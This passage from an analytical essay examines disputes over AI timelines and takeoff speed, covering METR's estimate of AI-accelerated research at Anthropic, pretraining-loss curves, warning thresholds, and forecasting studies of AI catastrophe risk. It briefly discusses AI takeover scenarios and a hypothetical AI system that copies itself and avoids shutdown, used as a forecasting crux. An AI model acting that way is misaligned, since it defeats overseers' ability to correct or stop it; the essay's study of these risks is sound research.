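Both groups signed the forecast, so its failure does not show which of them is right overall. The failure counts less against "AI 2027", whose authors had agreed "only barely" that the world would look much the same in early 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in September 2025 that no new breakthrough should make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow impacts even if capabilities advance rapidly. That is a fair reply about jobs and the economy, but the forecast they signed was about capabilities, and they were wrong about how quickly one of the most important would arrive.

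The other forecasts have done better so far. AI has largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025, and people still do most jobs. The forecast about the flight to Paris has three years left.

The AI Futures Project no longer accepts the forecast about strong AGI, and its forecasts now use milestones that avoid the term. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier since then.

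The large change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is very close to strong AGI1, and a year earlier none of their median forecasts for strong AGI1 was before 2030.

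Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. From it they calculated that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to be careful with the exact dates, because the group was still trying to work out why its model had gone wrong.

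Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these dates and still expect the economy to change slowly, because a superhuman researcher might work entirely inside an AI company. But Narayanan has qualified his view. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

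The qualification is sensible, but it makes part of the thesis nearly empty, because nobody denies that AI will go on having the same kind of effects until something makes its effects different. That leaves Narayanan's claim that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly make everyone unemployed, which "AI 2027" can test. The description of his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show puts his case more usefully, saying that AI is close enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for us to have "a road map to deal with it". We can then ask which parts of the map still apply. Electricity needed new wiring and new factories, and AI may need new laws and new habits, but electricity had no equivalent of AI helping to invent better AI.

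### Rejecting the word for opposite reasons

Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, objects to "normal" for a different reason in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that does not work as its sellers promise. She denies that AI has started to work since then, and asks whether people have merely become used to being deceived. She argues that calling AI the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies implies that technology always moves in one direction and that people have to go along with it. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American industry after the Second World War.

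Watters grants that her reading may be ungenerous, and it does attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor a view they reject. They say explicitly that technology does not determine its own future and that people can choose what to do with it. The dispute is partly verbal, because if both sides stop using "normal" and "inevitable", they agree on these points and also agree that those who warn of imminent superintelligence underestimate people's ability to respond.

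Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Watters about whether AI works and whether people should welcome it. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, while she wants people to feel free to refuse it. If she means that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work, the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that she is wrong. But her argument about power does not depend on that claim, because a company can use a tool that works well to take control away from teachers, and the tool's usefulness may even make it harder for teachers to object.

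She also has a point about the word "normal". People call something normal to describe it, but also to get others to stop objecting to it, so the title can work as one side of a metalinguistic negotiation whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor intended that. They themselves prefer "AI as Technology", which suggests that they would lose little by dropping the word.

Alexander and Watters would both say that AI is not a normal technology, but their agreement is merely verbal. Alexander means that AI may soon be far more capable than people, and Watters thinks that those who say so vastly exaggerate what it can do. Watters is closer than Alexander to Narayanan and Kapoor on that question, although she wants to refuse the technology they call normal.

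## Will AI takeoff be fast?

"AI 2027" predicts a fast takeoff and therefore doubts that AI will remain a normal technology. But people have measured the speed of takeoff in very different ways. "Distinguishing definitions of takeoff" collects about a dozen of them. Its author wrote it after being confused by people who argued for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff but, when asked to define the term, described something quite different from what the author had assumed.

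### Four things that "fast" has measured

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the speed of takeoff in calendar time. Takeoff begins when an AI system is roughly as capable as a human, and ends when it is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react.

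Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become too capable for the rest of the world to control, a scenario called "hard takeoff" or "foom". He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds it up further. Hanson replied that progress would be more even, so no project would outstrip everyone else. People came to call this the "slow" view, but Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, compared with more than 23 years at 3% annual growth.

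A third measure is continuity. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. In a continuous takeoff, AI stays close to what we would expect from past progress. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous therefore depends on which period we extrapolate from, because someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

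Continuous progress can also be very quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This takeoff would be continuous, and moderate on Bostrom's timescale.

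The fourth measure is growth in world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world. He therefore expected a slow takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over Hanson's side of the argument, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

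Christiano's test is much more exact than the other three measures. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should also come before the first two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. If output never doubles in a single year, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff".

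A fast takeoff in this sense would be very unusual. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The estimates for such early dates are sparse. Even the industrial revolution counts as slow by this standard.

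### A verdict that depends on 3% growth

To illustrate the test, suppose AI can replace people in any job, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because over the next year the total rises from 200 to 400.

| Years until the first one-year doubling begins | Human output | AI output | World output |
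|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Over these four years, world output grows by a factor of 1.98. This is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

Now let human output grow by 3% a year. If h is human output and a is AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, then 1.03h + 3a = 2(h + a), so a = 0.97h. World output at that moment is 1.97h. Four years earlier it was h/1.03⁴ + 0.97h/3⁴, or about 0.90h. It therefore grew by a factor of about 2.19 over those four years, so the takeoff is slow.

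Two forecasters could both expect AI output to triple every year, and agree about everything else AI will do, yet disagree about whether takeoff will be fast because only one of them expects the rest of the economy to grow. Both would expect world output to grow by about half in the year before the doubling begins, which would be extraordinary growth.

The test separates cases better when their growth rates are further apart. With constant human output, the factor is about 2.85 if AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, and 1.5 if it quadruples each year. The example also assumes that AI and people never make each other more productive. If they do, world output will rise earlier, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.

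### Why "slow" might come sooner

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people who hear that takeoff will be slow are often wrong to conclude that they have plenty of time. If AI improves steadily, companies can use each generation to help build the next, so very powerful AI may arrive earlier than it would if AI contributed little to AI research until the end. For example, a forecaster who expects steady gains that lead to superintelligence in 2030 believes in a "slow" takeoff, while one who expects little change until 2040 and then superintelligence within a month believes in a "fast" one.

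The essay proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives, because policymakers might otherwise confuse how abrupt progress will be with how soon it will come. These words are clearer than "slow" and "fast", but "smooth" sounds reassuring. One commenter objected that such words suggest ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and stay in control.

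Another commenter pointed out that a smooth takeoff can also be short. Suppose the first AI that could transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train, and superhuman AI takes 10³⁴. Both might be decades away, but a company that kept increasing its computing power could get from the first to the second in about a year, without any sudden jump.

Some commenters wanted to replace the pairs of words with durations, such as a "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff. One noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. A duration also needs a start and an end. For instance, one could ask how long it will take to go from AI that triples the research labour of an AI company to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. This is the best of the proposals, because two people who give different answers have a substantive dispute that they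 can state without the contested words.

### Kokotajlo's case against output

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo 2020) argues against measuring takeoff by economic output. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return matters most, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might depend on different abilities and come after different delays. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might bring a political faction to power, but to speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies may have to design new products and build factories.

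Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really speed up until around 1850. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect. In a comment on his essay, Matthew Barnett adds that a major new technology may even reduce output at first, because firms have to pay for restructuring before they benefit.

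In place of the output test, Kokotajlo calls a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold before the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn.
- The leading AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risks.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with many important things happening quickly.

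Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which his definition of fast takeoff and Christiano's give different answers. In one, new inventions take years to spread, so growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. This is fast by Christiano's test, but Kokotajlo calls it slow because by then weaker AI systems have already made fortunes and had alarming failures. In the other, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This is slow by Christiano's test, but Kokotajlo calls it fast.

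Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and deploy them before substantially better versions existed. This is a substantive disagreement about how soon inventions affect the economy.

Kokotajlo's scenarios show that output can be a poor guide to danger, though they don't show how often. As he recognises, some of the five conditions in his own definition can be met without the others, so two people who both expect a "slow" takeoff in his sense may expect very different things. It would be clearer to ask about each condition separately.

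### What the disputants still disagree about

To find the residual disputes, we can ban "takeoff", "fast", "slow" and "explosion", along with substitutes such as "foom" and "singularity". Most of what people argue about then comes down to four questions:

1. How far does AI speed up AI research?
2. Do the gains compound, or does each one become harder to get?
3. Which bottlenecks limit the process?
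4. How much warning will people get?

This list comes from applying the method of elimination to the definitions above, and none of the disputants has endorsed it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky still have plenty to disagree about. Yudkowsky thinks one project could make most of the gains by itself, while Hanson thinks each project will depend on advances elsewhere. The researcher Eric Drexler describes a range of possibilities between these, from the whole world working to improve a system to one system improving itself with almost no outside help. Hanson and Yudkowsky could each say where on this range they expect AI research to fall.

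Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most about the fourth question. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before very powerful AI exists. Kokotajlo reports that Yudkowsky has described how regulation might keep AI from changing the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. Their dispute is therefore substantive, and they later made a bet related to it. Other people who argue about "slow takeoff" may only be using the phrase differently.

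### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the first question comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

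METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' general capability. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

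Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR also tried to find out why progress had accelerated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which matches the estimate that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward.

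Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for messier work.

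The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from this training a year later.

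METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks that AI assistance explains most of it now. Its reasons are redacted. For now, nostalgebraist's explanation, a delayed benefit from a new training method, fits the public data about as well as METR's does. That benefit would eventually run out, while AI assistance should increase as the models improve.

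### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

"Twice as fast" can mean several things. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. A reader might take this to mean that AI has made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must have made them much more productive than that.

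Cotra starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. She thinks the true multiple is perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

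Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of finding better methods is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute grows no faster than before, researchers must do four times the work to double the rate and nine times the work to triple it. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about twelve.

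Cotra compares a tenfold increase to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Her figure is very uncertain, as she says, and depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller increase would be enough.

This leaves the second question, whether the gains compound. Better AI can do more research, but each advance may take more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes twelve months, and each doubling of capability doubles the research the company does per month. The time to the second doubling then depends on how much more research it takes than the first.

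| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In all three cases, AI does more and more of the research. But recursive self-improvement makes progress ever quicker only in the first case, and even there some physical limit would eventually stop the acceleration. Cotra thinks it's reasonable to expect AI to help researchers more and more as it improves. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's figure doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, because a single rise in the rate of progress is compatible with every row of the table.

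### OpenAI's prediction scores

A second set of data comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next at position i, the log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ. A lower number means better predictions.

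OpenAI published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

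This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though almost three years separate them. AI therefore improved rapidly during the years when the curve is flat.

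Some people also question the curve itself. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the code sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even if the bend is real, AI assistance may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, the curve steepened because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again.

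Broader measures of capability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Whether AI progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures from that period, and one of them, based on a programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anyone who says that progress is accelerating should therefore name the measure, since two people who cite different ones may not disagree.

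### Patel, Naam and Narayanan

Two sceptical pieces appeared in September 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam published "Where's the intelligence explosion?", and Narayanan published a Substack note that distinguished automating tasks from recursive self-improvement. Two months later, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI may be only a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects automated research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought this would take most of a decade.

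Besides METR's assessment, Patel cites two figures from the companies. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

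Narayanan's distinction is useful here because both figures measure the automation of tasks. They don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, or whether that model will shorten the wait for the one after it. Even if Patel is right that AI is automating AI research, Narayanan could deny that this amounts to recursive self-improvement. Their dispute would be verbal if they agreed about everything else.

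But Patel also argues that the automation will make progress much faster. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, little more than a year after winning Olympiad gold medals. Ord has objected that AI can prove statements but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because the companies mainly want to know which training methods work and don't care about theory for its own sake.

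Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already seen the value of its main component. Patel infers that a system that is persistent enough and knows enough neighbouring fields could find many more such advances.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the third question, about bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but a company has to train models to find out whether a new training method works, and some methods may show their value only in very large models. On Cotra's assumption, a hundred times as much research labour with the same computing power for experiments would speed up the search for better methods only tenfold. If labour could not substitute for experiments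 at all, adding researchers would not help once every chip was running a worthwhile test.

METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This favours Patel, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusion but not how it ruled out a shortage of computing power.

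Naam's question can also be restated without the word "explosion", by asking whether the measured rate of progress has risen. Mowshowitz grants that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. Naam's question was therefore reasonable in September, and METR's assessment has since partly answered it. The rate at Anthropic has probably risen, but nobody has shown publicly that it will keep rising.

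Patel and Narayanan's residual dispute is about whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does most of the research. Narayanan assumes that recursive self-improvement will not cause a sharp break with the past, so continued acceleration would count against his view. A good test would be whether progress keeps accelerating at that point even if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. If progress instead settled at about twice the old rate, Patel would have been right that AI would automate research but wrong that progress would keep accelerating as a result.

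### How much warning people get

Anthropic's warning may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR, which published the review almost four months later, thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Forecasters outside the company were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

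Whether a company has crossed a threshold can also depend on the wording. Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but they may still disagree about how much AI has already sped up its research.

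Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but warns that it doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. If a limit applied only to loss, companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and their models could become more dangerous without crossing the limit.

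World output would probably be a later warning sign than any of these measures. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, several times its usual rate. If superhuman AI arrived in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, and output began its first one-year doubling soon afterwards, a four-year doubling could not finish first. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's test, even if each new model had been only slightly better than the last.

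## What happens when opponents restate their dispute as forecasts and bets

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one, and people can put odds on that. Forecasters first need to agree on resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer. If two people read the criteria in the same way and still give very different probabilities, they disagree about more than the meaning of a word.

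Restating a dispute as a forecast differs from eliminating a word. Someone who bans a contested word may use any sentence that remains, including one about the past or about what people deserve, but a forecaster may use only sentences about events that somebody will be able to check. A real dispute may therefore produce no forecast. Forecasters can also keep a contested term such as "AI takeover" in a question and define it, but if the definition is vague, they may still disagree about what the question means. Finally, they may choose an event that has little to do with their original argument, whereas Chalmers's second step requires the new disagreement to be part of the old one.

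### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an unusually thorough attempt to restate such a dispute as forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The eleven sceptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended.

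For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
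| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the concerned group's estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was still more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate. Many participants also said that their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

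Very little of this gap seems to be verbal. The groups were answering the same question, and the Institute found that each could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had put first, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. "Severe harm" in that question covered extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. So when a sceptic says AI probably won't be a disaster and a concerned expert says it may well be, they may partly be talking about different centuries. But that question covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, so the figures don't show which change narrowed the gap.

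Both groups expected "powerful AI" this century, which could wrongly suggest that they expected it to have similar power over people. The Institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups gave almost the same probability that it would exist by 2100, yet their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. Some sceptics explained that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

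### Which answers would change minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030. The Institute judged each one by how much people expected the answer to change their forecasts for 2100, and separately estimated how much closer the answer would bring the two groups.

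In an invented example, Ana thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% and Ben thinks it is 1%. They consider whether evaluators will find an AI system by 2030 that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find such a system | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 29% | 5.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 14% | 0.5% |

Each person's current forecast is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely that person thinks each one is. For Ana this is 0.4 × 29 + 0.6 × 14 = 20, and for Ben it is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Neither can expect their forecast to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should have changed it already.

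Their gap can still shrink on average, because they disagree about what the evaluators will find. If Ben's 10% is correct, Ana's later forecast will average 0.1 × 29 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.5, so the average gap will fall from 19 points to 14.5. If Ana's 40% is correct, Ben's later forecast will average 2.5, and the gap will fall to 17.5. If they had instead agreed on the chance of such a finding, that chance was correct, and Ana would remain more worried than Ben whatever happened, the average gap would have stayed the same. People who agree on every near-term forecast therefore have little reason to expect near-term events to settle their long-term dispute.

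In the study, the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 5%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than any theoretical argument. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

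Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group. A highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

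The Forecasting Research Institute attributes some of the remaining gap to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. This is a substantive disagreement about which past events best predict the future, but it is hard to turn into a question that resolves by 2030.

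The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The Institute had also held a forecasting tournament in 2022, before the collaboration. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to that tournament found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

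That is a serious error, and it counts against the assumption that change is usually slow. The error may not have changed the sceptics' views on catastrophe much, because participants in the 2023 study had not treated progress in many AI capabilities as a strong crux. Most of that study's questions resolve in 2030, so we can't check until then whether people change their minds by as much as they said they would.

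### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano had even more trouble finding a question that divided them. When they debated takeoff in late 2021, they spent most of one long chat trying to work out where their views diverged. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, both expected everything to grow at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought we would then suddenly die, so the two futures look the same until very late.

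Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put a 25% chance on four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the end of the world looked close, and Christiano admitted it was "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out then. The growth figures also had to come from an accounting scheme both men found plausible, so they might have argued about the accounting.

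Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

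The stake was one "bit" of credibility, a factor of two. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome 16% and Christiano 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain far less, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. One commenter thought doubling anyone's credibility over this was far too much. Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

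In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that both solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano conceded the bet on gold to Yudkowsky, though he had thought it likely that AI would fail on the hardest problem, as both models did.

The terms contained a verbal dispute of their own, though they had seemed clear in 2022. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest it entered. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote a clarification on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said he would have given about 10% rather than 8% if AI systems could attempt the 2025 problems until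 the end of the year. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

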